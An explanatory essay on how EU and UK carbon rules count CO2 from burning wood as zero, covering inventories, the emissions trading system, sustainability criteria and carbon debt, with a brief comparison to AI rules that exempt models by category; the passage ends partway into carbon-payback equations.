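# Counting wood burning as zero: exemptions by definition in carbon accounting and in AI rules

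## How burning wood comes to be counted as zero

Bioenergy is energy from recently living matter. In Europe much of it comes from wood, which households, factories and power stations burn as logs, chips or compressed pellets. Burning wood releases carbon dioxide (CO2), as burning coal or gas does, but under the carbon rules of the European Union and the United Kingdom, a power station reports the CO2 from its wood as zero. Regulators call this zero rating, and they call the CO2 biogenic to distinguish it from fossil-fuel CO2.

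Wood burning is counted as zero on one of two premises. Either somebody counts the carbon in the forest where the tree grew, or new growth takes the carbon out of the air again. Supporters consider this ordinary bookkeeping that avoids counting the same tonne twice, while critics consider it a hidden subsidy for a fuel that can add to warming for decades. They disagree partly because the zero appears in several rules and serves a different purpose in each.

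Some rules for artificial intelligence (AI) work the same way as these climate rules. They exempt certain kinds of model because of their label or how developers made them, regardless of how risky the models might prove in tests.

### What leaves the chimney

An emission factor is the amount of CO2 a fuel releases for each unit of heat it supplies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, publishes default factors for countries without better figures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which sets the rules for monitoring emissions in the EU's carbon market, reproduces many of them, including 94.6 kg of CO2 per gigajoule (GJ) for ordinary bituminous coal and 56.1 for natural gas. The row for wood has a dash instead of a number. The missing default is about 112 kg per GJ for air-dry wood, according to Climatiq's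 *Wood / Wood waste (air dry) (net CV)* (2023), a commercial database entry that takes the value from the EU's carbon border rules.

For the same heat, wood emits about 18% more CO2 than coal and twice as much as gas. Drier wood emits somewhat less. Aarhus University in Denmark uses values of 98.7 kg of CO2 per GJ for firewood, 99.7 for wood waste and 105.6 for wood chips, which rise with water content. By these values, wood emits 4% to 12% more than coal.

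Chemistry explains why wood emits more CO2 per megawatt-hour than coal, and coal more than gas. Natural gas is mostly methane, and the hydrogen in methane supplies much of the heat and turns to water. Coal is mostly carbon. Wood already contains a lot of oxygen, so its carbon yields less heat, and some of that heat evaporates the water in the wood. If a steam plant converts 38% of its fuel's heat into electricity and a modern gas plant converts 55%, generating a megawatt-hour emits roughly 1,060 kg of CO2 from wood, 900 kg from coal and 370 kg from gas.

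The serious dispute is over the carbon that trees absorb, not over these amounts. A tree draws its carbon from the air as it grows, and if the forest regrows after felling, the new trees absorb carbon too. Coal does not re-form on any timescale that matters to policy. But a boiler releases in minutes the carbon that a tree absorbed over decades. IEA Bioenergy, an international research network that largely defends the fuel, acknowledges this mismatch for forests where stands take decades to regrow.

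It also matters what would have happened to the wood otherwise. Branches and sawdust would often have rotted or burned within years, whereas a healthy tree might have kept growing. According to IEA Bioenergy, most wood burned for energy is a by-product or residue, and using it typically benefits the climate in the short term. The network advises against burning high-quality trunks from slow-growing forests. An emission factor, whether zero or not, includes none of this information.

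### The convention in national inventories

The practice of counting wood burning as zero began in the greenhouse gas inventories that governments compile each year under the UN climate convention, which are sorted into sectors such as energy, industry and land. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *CO2 emissions from biomass combustion* (2022) traces the treatment of biomass to methods that the IPCC proposed in the 1990s. These methods were based on the assumption that burning releases CO2 that growing plants had recently absorbed, largely within the same country. This assumption is more accurate for firewood than for pellets shipped across an ocean.

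In the land sector, compilers track the carbon held in forests and soils. They record a fall in that stock in the inventory as an emission and a rise as a removal. Suppose foresters fell a million tonnes of wood for fuel. At the Commission's reference value of 15.6 GJ per tonne and 112 kg of CO2 per GJ, burning that wood will emit about 1.75 million tonnes of CO2. The compilers have already recorded the loss in the land sector, in the year of the harvest. If they also recorded the CO2 under energy when the wood was burned, they would count the same 1.75 million tonnes twice and add 3.5 million tonnes to the national total.

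*Impacts on the Global Climate* (2017), a report by the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that countries could in principle report the carbon at harvest or at combustion, and that the IPCC chose the land sector for consistency. The emissions are still listed under energy as a memo item, which is shown in the table but left out of the total. Chatham House added up these memo items and found that biomass energy in developed countries emitted about 4.16 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2008 to 2012.

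The convention covers only CO2. Methane and nitrous oxide from the same fire stay in the energy total, because their amounts depend on how the fuel burns and cannot be estimated from a survey of forest carbon. This explanation comes from a passage in the IPCC's 2019 guidelines, which *IPCC on biomass power generation carbon accounting* reproduces with commentary from Drax, the company that runs the UK's largest power station, fuelled by wood pellets. As a simplification, the guidelines also assume by default that the carbon annual crops such as maize take up and release cancels out within the year. This default does not extend to forest stands, which take longer than a year to grow back.

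If an operator captures biogenic CO2 and stores it underground, a process known as bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), the energy sector shows a negative emission. That sector already counts the release of biogenic CO2 as zero, so subtracting the captured CO2 takes the entry below zero. This is correct within the convention, provided the land sector has recorded the harvest.

In the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its inventory experts write that the omission from the energy total should not be read as "a conclusion about the sustainability, or carbon neutrality of bioenergy". They add that the guidelines do not assume neutrality even where people think the wood was sustainably produced, and that the approach requires complete coverage of all sectors, including land. The guidelines offer no method for working out the full emissions of bioenergy for an individual industry.

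### From the inventory to the carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is one such partial account. It covers power stations, factories, aircraft and ships, whose operators must surrender one allowance for each tonne of CO2 they report, but it does not cover forests.

Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the law that set up the system, contains the basic calculation:

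emissions = activity data × emission factor × oxidation factor

Activity data here means the quantity of fuel. The emission factor converts it into CO2, and the oxidation factor corrects for carbon left unburned in the ash. For biomass that meets the EU's sustainability and greenhouse gas criteria, the annex sets the emission factor at zero, so the calculated emissions are zero however much wood is burned. The criteria were added later. *Emission factor and sustainability of biomass under the new MAR regulation*, a practitioners' commentary on earlier rules, describes a zero factor that applied to solid wood without any sustainability test. The dash was already in the factor table of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 601/2012* (2012).

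Current practice has an extra step. The European Commission's *Biomass and other zero-rating under the EU ETS* (2025) tells plant operators to start from a "preliminary" emission factor based on all the carbon in the fuel, such as 112 for wood. If the fuel meets the applicable criteria, zero rating reduces this factor to zero. If it fails them, the preliminary factor becomes final and the operator owes allowances as though the wood were fossil fuel. Biomass to which no criteria apply is always zero-rated.

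The Commission describes zero rating as a measure against double counting. Without it, the ETS itself would still count the carbon only once, because forest owners don't surrender allowances for felling trees. The second count is in national land-sector inventories. A defender of zero rating can fairly argue that EU governments have separate obligations for their land sectors, so charging the power station as well would burden the same carbon twice. This argument holds to the extent that a government actually bears a cost for the harvest, which depends on where the wood came from and how that country keeps its accounts.

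Chatham House distinguishes *reporting* emissions, which means estimating and publishing them, from *accounting* for them, which means applying agreed rules to measure progress against a target. The IPCC wrote its convention for reporting. The ETS goes further than either by putting a price on emissions. When a tonne emitted from coal costs an allowance and a tonne from wood costs nothing, where the carbon is recorded affects which fuel a plant buys.

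### The zero inside the sustainability test

The criteria come from the Renewable Energy Directive (RED), under which member states count and support renewable energy. Its 2018 version, RED II, includes a formula for the greenhouse gases of a biomass fuel, in the European Union's *Rules for calculating the greenhouse gas impact of biomass fuels* (2018):

total = (harvest + land use + processing + transport + burning) − (soil carbon + storage + replacement)

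The harvest term includes cultivation, and the land-use term covers carbon lost when land changes its use. The subtractions are for carbon that better farming builds up in soil, CO2 stored underground, and captured CO2 that replaces fossil CO2 in products. For burning, which the directive calls the "fuel in use", CO2 from a biomass fuel counts as zero, but methane and nitrous oxide are included. The harvest term also leaves out the CO2 that plants absorb during cultivation. The land-use term does not cover carbon lost through ordinary forestry, because a forest that loggers fell and leave to regrow has not changed its use.

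Default values in the same annex show how this affects the result. One example is pellets made from tree trunks at a mill with a wood-fired heat and power plant, then transported 2,500 to 10,000 km. Their default emissions, in grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of fuel, are 1.4 for cultivation, 0.9 for processing, 5.3 for transport and 0.3 for gases other than CO2 released in burning, for a total of 7.9. At an electrical efficiency of 25%, which matches the annex's percentages, this comes to 32 g per megajoule of electricity. The fossil comparator is 183 g, so the official saving is 83%.

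Adding the 112 g from the chimney would bring the figure to about 480 g, or 2.6 times the comparator. At 38% efficiency it would still be around 315 g. Neither number is a fair assessment of the fuel, since both count the carbon released by burning but not any carbon reabsorbed by regrowth. They do show how much the result depends on whether chimney emissions are counted. If the mill uses gas for heat and grid electricity for its machines, the default saving for the same pellets falls to 21%. Much of the difference arises because carbon dioxide from wood burned at the mill also counts as zero.

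The ETS counts emissions from burning wood as zero if the wood meets the RED criteria. Where those criteria include a minimum greenhouse gas saving, operators calculate the saving with the CO2 from the chimney already set to zero. A fuel can therefore fail this test because of emissions from a long voyage or a gas-fired dryer, but not because the forest it came from grows slowly.

The United Kingdom now runs its own carbon market and kept the EU monitoring regulation as domestic law. Under that regulation, any fuel made wholly of biomass has a default biomass fraction of 100%, and operators have to determine the fraction only for mixed fuels. A fuel's emission factor is its preliminary factor multiplied by its fossil share, so for pure wood it is 112 × 0, which is zero. UK guidance has allowed operators to apply this to solid wood simply because it is wood, but has asked for sustainability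 evidence when they burn liquid biofuels for energy.

### One year's report of a wood-fired plant

Suppose a plant in the EU burns a million tonnes of wood in a year, all of it with valid sustainability papers, and 5,000 tonnes of gas oil to start its boilers. The plant is hypothetical, but the calorific values and the emission factor for oil come from the Commission's reference table. Annex IV requires the operator to list activity data, emission factors, oxidation factors, total emissions and uncertainty. The figures for the year are below, with the intermediate steps included and uncertainty left out.

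| Line | Wood | Gas oil | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 1,000,000 t | 5,000 t | Weighing and delivery records |
| Heat content | 15.6 GJ/t | 43.0 GJ/t | Reference table or laboratory |
| Preliminary emission factor | 112 kg/GJ | 74.1 kg/GJ | Default value or laboratory |
| Share that is not zero-rated | 0% | 100% | Type of fuel and sustainability papers |
| Emission factor applied | 0 | 74.1 kg/GJ | The two lines above, multiplied |
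| Oxidation factor | 1 | 1 | Default |
| Reported emissions | 0 t | 15,932 t | Calculation |
| Allowances to surrender | 0 | 15,932 | One per tonne |
| CO2 leaving the chimney | 1,747,200 t | 15,932 t | Physical amount, outside the ETS total for wood |

Staff weigh the fuel, a laboratory may test it, and an independent verifier must be satisfied with a high degree of certainty that the data are sound. The operator then multiplies the figure for wood by zero. Some plants also measure CO2 directly in the flue gas, and the operator then deducts the zero-rated part. Drax says in its commentary on the IPCC text that it reports its stack emissions but has not had to surrender EU ETS allowances for them.

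If the plant had drawn the same heat from coal, it would have reported 1,475,760 tonnes. At an assumed price of €70 per allowance, it would pay about €103 million a year for allowances with coal and nothing with wood. With gas, it would report 875,160 tonnes and pay about €61 million.

If the papers for a tenth of the wood go missing, that 100,000 tonnes takes its full emission factor and the operator owes 174,720 allowances, even though nothing in the boiler has changed. A laboratory can tell wood from fossil fuel by radiocarbon, an isotope that has long since decayed in coal and gas, but according to the Commission's guidance, no analysis can tell zero-rated biomass from other biomass. The wood's status comes from documents about its origin. A verifier can check these, but they contain no measurement of how the harvest affected the forest's carbon.

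### Reported elsewhere, carbon neutral, renewable

Three statements about wood circulate as if they meant the same thing, and each needs its own evidence.

The emissions from a given load of wood are "reported elsewhere" if the country of origin has entered the loss of forest carbon in its land sector. Use Wood Fuel's *The use of biomass for climate change mitigation* (2020), a defence of the fuel, relies on this reporting to deny that there is a loophole. It argues that governments report every harvest, for energy or anything else, as a CO2 emission from land. This is a correct account of the inventory rules. In making this argument, the paper also concedes that the inventories do not treat wood as carbon neutral, since they show an emission when the tree is cut.

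Calling wood burning "carbon neutral" means that it adds no CO2 to the atmosphere over some stated period, compared with what would otherwise have happened. An entry in an energy table cannot establish that. But Drax's commentary describes the zero in the energy sector as "carbon neutral", and *Bioenergy is carbon neutral*, from the Bioenergy Association, a New Zealand trade body, says the IPCC guidelines recognise wood from sustainably managed plantations as carbon neutral. The IPCC's own answer contradicts this. Chatham House thinks the reporting convention led many policymakers to regard biomass as carbon neutral, which the IPCC did not intend. There is more agreement about the phrase itself, which IEA Bioenergy also calls unhelpful because people use it in different senses.

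A resource is called "renewable" if its supply can grow back. EU law also treats "renewable" as a legal category, which includes biomass because of its biological origin. A forest can be renewable and still hold less carbon for fifty years after a harvest.

A question-and-answer sheet that Drax published in 2025 mixes these claims. Asked whether biomass emits more CO2 than coal, the company answers no. It cites biomass's classification as renewable, a lifecycle comparison that depends on sustainable sourcing, and a fall of about 99% in its reported emissions. The answer is wrong for emissions at the chimney, by the factors given above, and may be right or wrong for lifecycle emissions, depending on the forest. The 99% fall is largely due to the convention, which leaves biogenic CO2 out of the reported figure.

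Corporate accounting rules describe the same practice in stricter terms. *Biomass Combustion in IPCC, GHG Protocol, SBTi, and CDP* (2023), a compilation by the Japanese environmental organisation Global Environmental Forum, quotes the GHG Protocol, the most widely used standard for company emissions. Its guidance on purchased electricity is that biofuels should not get a zero emission factor, and that companies should report the CO2 from burning them separately, outside the "scopes" that make up the usual total. That total is much the same as it would be with a zero factor, but readers can also see the CO2 left out of it.

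### Exemption by definition

The zero for wood is an exemption by definition, meaning a rule that leaves a category out of a count or a duty because of what it is, without measuring the individual case. Qualifying wood counts as zero however much CO2 is emitted by burning it. The ETS Directive also contains exemptions that depend on a measured quantity. For example, a commercial airline is exempt if its flights emit less than 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, and it loses that exemption once they reach that amount.

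The European Union's directive also treats the two defaults differently. Plants use a default oxidation factor unless the operator can demonstrate that a figure for the specific activity is more accurate. The biomass factor has no such clause, so an operator, regulator or neighbour with good data on the forest cannot replace the zero with another number. The present EU rule is a mixed case, because wood has to qualify for its category and can fail. But the qualifying conditions cover how people harvested, processed and moved the wood, not the quantity that the exemption leaves out.

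An exemption by definition can still be reasonable. It is cheap to administer, and investors can plan around it. Where the premise holds for the whole category, measuring each case would add cost without changing the result; the IPCC's default for annual crops is probably an example. Ideally, somebody would check the premise before fixing the category. The IPCC did this for peat, which consists of partly decayed plants and might have been classed as biomass. Lifecycle studies found its emissions comparable to those of fossil fuels, so the IPCC has countries count its CO2 in full. Burning peat emits 106 kg of CO2 per GJ, slightly less than burning air-dry wood, so the difference in treatment reflects only a judgement about how the carbon gets back into the ground. For wood, that judgement varies from one forest to the next.

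### The terms for AI models

Readers need five terms to follow the AI cases. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An open derivative is a modified version of such a model that someone releases in turn. A biological model is one trained mainly on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences.

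Lawmakers who write duties for AI developers have to decide which models to leave out, and some have done so by the type of model, its origin or the compute used in its latest round of training. Each omission rests on a premise, which for a fine-tuned model may be that the changes are too small to matter or that the original developer has already assessed the risk. The premise about the original developer resembles the carbon accounting claim that emissions are "reported elsewhere", and one can check it by asking for the assessment. Checking whether the changes are small enough requires tests on the fine-tuned model itself.

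## Checking whether the carbon is counted in the forest instead

Emissions from burning wood are counted as zero at the power station on the premise that the carbon is recorded in the land sector of the country where the tree grew. Testing this premise requires finding that record and checking whether it has consequences for anyone.

### A worldwide convention in a partial system

Tim Searchinger of Princeton University and twelve colleagues set out the main objection in the journal *Science* in 2009. They accepted the inventory convention itself, because nearly all countries report emissions from both land and energy to the United Nations. If growers in Southeast Asia clear forest to make palm biodiesel for Europe, Europe can leave out the exhaust emissions because the Asian countries report the emissions from clearing the forest.

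Carbon goes uncounted when lawmakers adopt the rule that counts wood burning as zero in the energy sector but don't also count the carbon lost from the land. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped developed countries' emissions, put no limit on land use in developing countries. The EU ETS doesn't cover forests. Under such a cap, emissions from burning wood in Europe count as zero and clearing the forest isn't counted, so burning an old forest counts as a 100% cut in energy emissions.

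A tighter cap also makes a zero-rated fuel more valuable. The 2009 article cites a model in which CO2 is held at 450 parts per million under this accounting. In the model, energy crops replace virtually all natural forest and savannah by 2065, and the clearing releases up to 37 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. This illustrates the incentive under extreme conditions but provides little evidence about the effect of European pellet demand.

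The article proposed counting CO2 at every chimney and exhaust pipe, then crediting biomass for any extra carbon that its production takes up. Kline, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, agreed that the accounting should cover more, but he and his co-signatories replied that this proposal would make matters worse by adding complexity and uncertainty. They said a solution has to be practical and verifiable. They had a point, because a regulator can weigh fuel but has to estimate how much carbon is extra.

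### The baseline error

*Correcting a fundamental error in greenhouse gas accounting related to bioenergy* (Haberl, Sprinz and colleagues, 2012) discusses what counts as extra. It grew out of an opinion by the scientific committee of the European Environment Agency and shares an author with the 2009 paper. Haberl and colleagues argue that a tree would have gone on absorbing carbon if nobody had cut it. They therefore call it a baseline error to defend wood burning, as people often do, on the grounds that it only returns carbon the tree took from the air.

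They give the example of a hectare of abandoned cropland, which turns into forest and stores carbon if left alone. In western Ukraine, forests on such land have taken up almost a tonne of carbon per hectare each year, or more than 3 tonnes of CO2. If a farmer plants energy crops there instead, fossil emissions fall, but the power station still emits CO2 and the hectare no longer gains a forest. Subtracting the crop's uptake from the power station's emissions counts uptake that would mostly have happened anyway.

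On this argument, bioenergy lowers atmospheric carbon only if it causes additional plant growth or uses material that would soon have decayed. As a formula:

net CO2 added = CO2 from burning − additional growth − decay avoided

The last two terms depend on what would have happened without the bioenergy. Burning a tonne of bone-dry wood releases about 1.8 tonnes of CO2. If the wood is logging waste that would have rotted within a few years, the emissions from avoided decay soon approach 1.8 tonnes and the net addition approaches zero. If the wood comes from a healthy tree, both deductions start near zero, and the net addition shrinks only as the new trees catch up with the growth the old tree would have made.

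Haberl and colleagues rank fuels by how large the error is likely to be when their emissions are counted as zero. They rate the error very high for energy crops that replace forest, and high for live trees, even where the forest regrows. The error varies for crop residues, is low for high-yielding crops on unused grassland, and is small or absent for logging waste and for organic waste that would otherwise go to landfill. Zero is therefore about right for some of the wood that European plants burn.

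The same error can occur when the harvest is sustainable. Suppose a forest's growth takes up 100 tonnes of CO2 a year and foresters remove 60 tonnes' worth for fuel. The forest's carbon stock still rises by 40 tonnes, so an inspector would find nothing wrong. Without the harvest it would have risen by about 100 tonnes, so the forest stores 60 tonnes less than it would have.

It is an error to credit a power station with forest growth that would have happened anyway. A complete national inventory avoids this error because it adds up actual changes in forest carbon and actual fossil emissions. Lost growth appears in the inventory as a smaller sink (a forest or soil that absorbs more carbon than it releases). Finding the land-sector entry therefore shows that the accounts are complete, but not whether burning that wood reduced emissions.

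### Where the entry goes missing

Some wood comes from countries that have no binding target for their land sector. IEA Bioenergy's *The use of forest biomass for climate change mitigation* (2020) acknowledged that coverage was incomplete under the Kyoto Protocol but expected the Paris Agreement to close the gap, since all parties would include land in their national accounting. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *Greenhouse gas emissions from burning US-sourced woody biomass* (2021), a summary of research with Chatham House, found that most Paris pledges had no separate land-sector target. Relatively few mentioned accounting rules for land, and their methods varied. A country may therefore report a loss of forest carbon without breaking any commitment.

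The EU's land-sector law, the LULUCF Regulation, does not apply to imported wood. According to *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), imports are covered by the sustainability criteria in the Renewable Energy Directive. One way to meet them is to show that the country of origin is a party to the Paris Agreement and that its reported land-sector emissions do not exceed its removals. A country with large growing forests can meet the emissions condition even as its wood fuel exports rise, as long as its land sector as a whole absorbs at least as much as it emits.

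Within the EU, forest accounts can leave out carbon lost to fuel harvesting when the reference level already includes that harvest. For 2021 to 2025, member states compared their managed forests with a projection based on past harvesting. Suppose a country's forests would absorb 30 million tonnes of CO2 a year with no fuel harvest and 20 million with the usual one, so the projection is 20 million. If foresters harvest as usual, the country reports a sink of 20 million tonnes to the UN, but its EU account shows a change of zero. If they take enough extra fuel wood to cut the sink to 18 million tonnes, the account shows a debit of 2 million, although the whole fuel harvest has reduced the sink by 12 million.

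This method does count growth in bioenergy. Governments had to assume that the split between wood for energy and wood for materials stayed as it was in 2000 to 2009, and the EU General Court accepted that any increase in harvesting for energy would therefore appear as a debit. But demand that already existed in the base period is included in the projection, so it does not appear as a debit. The EU's 2030 target reduces this problem because it is set as an absolute amount of net removals.

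Kyoto had a different weakness. Most developed countries had regrowing forests that earned them more "forest management" credits than they could normally use. According to the 2009 article, a country with emissions from clearing land could use these spare credits to cancel up to 9 million tonnes of those emissions a year. Within that limit, a tonne of credit cancelled each additional tonne of loss, so the loss was recorded but did not change the country's total.

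Forest data are also less reliable than fuel data. Power station operators weigh their deliveries, whereas forest surveyors measure sample plots and estimate the rest. Haberl and colleagues note that estimates of carbon below ground are especially uncertain, and Chatham House adds that land-sector emissions vary naturally far more than those of other sectors. If surveyors knew a sink of 236 million tonnes to within 20%, their margin of error would be 47 million tonnes, enough to hide the harvest for several large power stations.

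Even if a country records the forest's carbon loss correctly, the plant's costs may not change, because the country reports the loss but a company chooses the fuel. Woodwell Climate Research Center points out that higher reported land-use emissions in the countries of origin would have no bearing on the companies that burn the wood. The entry affects the plant only if a government passes the cost on by taxing felling or paying owners to leave trees standing, which would raise the price of the fuel.

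### One tonne of American pellets in the books

The United States supplies most of the pellets that Britain imports. One tonne of pellets from the US South-East, with 7% water and 17 GJ of heat, releases about 1.7 tonnes of CO2 when burned, at 1.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of dry wood. The table shows how its carbon is counted in both countries' national inventories and in the British power station's carbon market account, assuming that the wood came from live trees.

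| Stage | US inventory | UK inventory | Plant's allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felling | About 1.7 t of CO2 lost from the land sector, plus decay of roots and branches | No entry | 0 |
| Drying, milling and road transport | Fossil fuel under energy; wood burned in the dryer under land | No entry | 0 |
| Ocean crossing | Memo item if the ship refuels there, outside the national total | Memo item if the ship refuels there, outside the national total | 0 |
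| Burning | No entry | Memo item of about 1.7 t; only methane and nitrous oxide in the total | 0 |
| For comparison, the same heat from coal | No entry | About 1.6 t under energy | About 1.6 |

Each entry follows the rules. When the plant burns this tonne of pellets instead of coal, Britain's reported total immediately falls by about 1.6 tonnes. The matching loss is in the American land sector, but nobody can identify it there. The Environmental Paper Network complains in *How UN carbon accounting for biomass has created a biomass delusion* (2023) that land-sector accounts show only the overall change in forests from all causes, without separating the part due to energy. The network campaigns against wood burning, but it describes the inventories accurately.

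No mechanism obliges the United States to make up for the lost 1.7 tonnes elsewhere. It left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so it no longer has even a pledge under that treaty to count them against. IEA Bioenergy replies that forest carbon stocks in the US South-East are rising steadily and that pellets take only a small share of the harvest. Both statements are compatible with the trace, because the pellet harvest may have slowed the rise even though the region's forests still absorb more carbon than they lose.

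If the same tonne had come from sawdust that a mill would otherwise have burned as waste, its carbon would have left the American land sector anyway. Switching from coal would then have cut real emissions by nearly as much as the British accounts show, though those accounts are the same in both cases.

### How much the zero leaves out

The largest estimate for the EU comes from Duncan Brack, who also wrote Chatham House's 2017 report. His *Quantifying the loophole and sustainability impacts of bioenergy being rated zero emissions* (2022), written for the conservation group BirdLife, puts the CO2 from biomass in the ETS at 234 million tonnes in 2019, more than 15% of the emissions that plants reported. BirdLife Europe's *Industries dodge 12 billion euro bill annually due to emissions loophole* (2022) values the missing allowances at about €12 billion a year, which implies a price of around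 €51 per tonne.

The 234 million tonnes are gross emissions from burning, including CO2 from sawmill waste and other residues that would soon have released their carbon anyway. The figure therefore measures the size of the exemption but overstates the harm to the climate. The €12 billion is not a revenue forecast, because some plants would burn less wood if they had to pay, and the extra demand for allowances would raise their price.

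BirdLife called this the first quantification, but Transport & Environment's *Biomass ‘zero’ rating sees up to 150m tonnes CO2 escape ETS* describes an earlier joint report with BirdLife and the European Environmental Bureau. That report estimated that up to 150 million tonnes of CO2, or up to 7% of ETS emissions, went uncounted. The share roughly doubled between the two estimates, partly because the reported total for fossil fuels shrank. BirdLife Europe also cites Commission scenarios in which biomass use in the ETS grows by a further 9% to 19% by 2030 and 66% to 80% by 2050.

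Woodwell Climate Research Center used a broader method for American pellets. Its researchers added up the CO2 from burning, the energy used in the supply chain, the growth lost when loggers cut live trees, and the decay of roots and unused branches. The total was 13 to 16 million tonnes of CO2 for the 5.5 million tonnes of US pellets that Britain burned for energy in 2019. At 1.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of pellets, burning accounts for roughly 9 million tonnes of this, and the other items for 4 to 7 million.

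Almost none of it appears in the UK's national inventory. Including it would have raised emissions from British electricity by 22% to 27% and the national total by 2.8% to 3.6%. The researchers projected 17 to 20 million tonnes a year by 2025, followed by a fall as subsidies ended. Their total does not subtract emissions from the coal or gas that the pellets replaced, so it is not the net effect of burning wood. But it accounts for the wood itself more fully than Brack's figure does, because it includes lost growth.

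Zero rating also changes how fast countries appear to be cutting emissions. The 28-state EU, which included the UK, reported a 26% fall in energy-related emissions between 1990 and 2019. According to Woodwell Climate Research Center, the fall would have been 15% if the CO2 from all bioenergy had been included. The UK's reduction between 1990 and 2018 would have been 32% instead of 38%.

### The shrinking European sink

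If the land sector records the carbon, heavier harvesting should show up there. The EU's net land sink, which consists mostly of forests, shrank by almost a third, from about 348 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2013 to 236 million in 2022. These official figures come from the EU's reports to the UN and are cited in Searchinger (2024), *Report Regarding the Legal and Scientific Legitimacy of Treating Biomass*, which was written for two environmental groups. The 2022 figure is 74 million tonnes short of the 310 million that EU law requires by 2030.

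The European Commission's latest assessment, *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026), states that carbon removals by land have improved recently but remain well below the level needed for 2030. The independent European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change calculated that the land sink weakened by an average of 6 million tonnes a year between 2005 and 2022. To reach the 2030 target, it would have to grow by 8 million tonnes a year from 2023 to 2030.

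The board attributes the decline to slower forest growth, natural disturbances and greater demand for wood. Growth slows as trees age and during drought, while storms, fires and bark beetles kill trees. Searchinger calls increased harvesting one of the main reasons and cites a finding by the Commission's research centre that about half of the wood harvested in the EU goes directly or indirectly to energy. That finding doesn't establish how much bioenergy contributed to the decline, because energy would use a large part of the wood even if the fuel harvest had stayed steady.

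The causes are hard to separate. After a beetle outbreak, owners often fell the dead spruce and sell it, so a natural loss enters the statistics as a harvest, and some of that wood ends up as fuel. The trees would have kept growing if the beetles had not killed them, but much of the dead wood would have decayed even if no power station had burned it. The inventory records the combined loss and has no separate line for energy, so the shrinking sink shows that losses are being counted, but not how much wood burning contributed to them.

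### Would counting at the chimney count twice?

IEA Bioenergy denies that there is an accounting error to correct, since inventories do not treat wood as carbon neutral. It concedes that a country importing wood reports no emissions from burning it, and that this could be criticised as outsourcing. But it compares this with Europeans buying goods made in China, where the emissions from making them are counted. It adds that the EU has already responded by requiring that forests regenerate and maintain their carbon stocks over the long term.

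The Commission made a similar argument in a July 2022 decision, after environmental groups challenged its rules on which bioenergy investments count as green. According to the EU General Court judgment that upheld the decision, the Commission argued that member states account for biogenic emissions in their inventories and towards their 2030 commitments, while other rules cover fossil emissions from the supply chain within the EU. It said that counting the burning of forest wood in the energy sector as well could lead to double accounting. The court found that the Commission had never implied that recording these emissions reduces their effect on the climate.

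The Commission weakened the defence elsewhere in the decision by conceding that the directive's criteria for harvesting and for land-sector accounting did not "address significant climate change mitigation on their own". It relied on the separate test for greenhouse gas savings to secure the climate benefit, but that test counts the CO2 from burning, the largest emission, as zero. If the harvest rules do not secure the benefit either, the case for the zero rests almost entirely on the land-sector entry.

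*What the European Commission isn't telling you about bioenergy* (Booth 2026), an open letter from the campaign group Partnership for Policy Integrity, argues that the ETS exists to cut emissions by pricing them, while national inventories do the counting. It also calls the worry about double counting selective. The directive's savings formula includes CO2 from fossil fuel burned while producing and moving the wood, which governments already report elsewhere.

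Searchinger points out that the EU reports diesel emissions to the UN, but nobody concludes that its energy laws may treat diesel as carbon neutral. Coal is an even closer comparison, because a tonne of CO2 from a coal plant appears in both the national inventory and the plant's ETS report. Regulators do not call this double counting, since they never add the two figures together. The comparison with imported factory goods has the same problem. The EU now imposes a border charge on emissions from imported steel and cement, because recording those emissions in China's inventory does not affect the price in Europe. The charge does not cover wood pellets.

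Double counting would be a mistake in a calculation that combines energy and land, such as progress towards the EU's net climate targets, which apply to emissions minus removals. The inventory should therefore stay as it is, and the carbon price should use a separate figure. A plant could also be charged twice if a government already makes forest owners or wood buyers pay for the lost carbon. The plant should then get a deduction for what it has paid through the price of its fuel.

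The critics therefore have the better argument about the carbon market, and the defenders are right about the inventory. Charging for the full 112 kg of CO2 per GJ would still be wrong for logging waste and sawdust, just as charging nothing is wrong for wood from a healthy tree. Setting a charge that reflects this difference would require estimating what would have happened to the forest without the harvest, and over how many years.

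## Calculating a carbon payback period

A payback period is the number of years until a switch from fossil fuel to wood stops adding CO2 to the air. Calculating it takes only simple algebra, but choosing the inputs is hard.

### Debt, payback and parity

Carbon debt is the extra CO2 in the air after a power plant burns wood, compared with what would have happened to the wood, the forest and the power supply without the bioenergy (the counterfactual). The European Commission's glossary entry *carbon debt* counts only the part of the wood's emissions that exceeds those of the fossil system. *On the Science of Carbon Debt* (Strengers, Matthews and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, instead counts all the net CO2 from the forest and lists the avoided fossil emissions separately. The payback period is the same because both methods subtract the avoided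 fossil emissions before treating the debt as cleared.

It matters more which forest the analyst compares with. Mitchell, Harmon and O'Connell (2012), in *Carbon debt and carbon sequestration parity in forest bioenergy production*, distinguish two dates. A forest has repaid its debt when the carbon in it, plus the fossil carbon that the wood has replaced, equals what the forest held before the harvest. It reaches parity when the same sum equals what the forest would hold by then if it were still standing. Arranged so that a positive number means carbon still owed, their equations are:

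debt remaining = S(0) − S(t) − η × H(t)

gap to parity = U(t) − S(t) − η × H(t)

S(t) is the carbon in the harvested forest after t years, U(t) is the carbon in the same forest without harvesting, and H(t) is all the carbon that loggers have removed by then. The factor η (eta) is the fossil carbon that each tonne of carbon in the wood replaces. Mitchell and colleagues put it at 0.51 on average.

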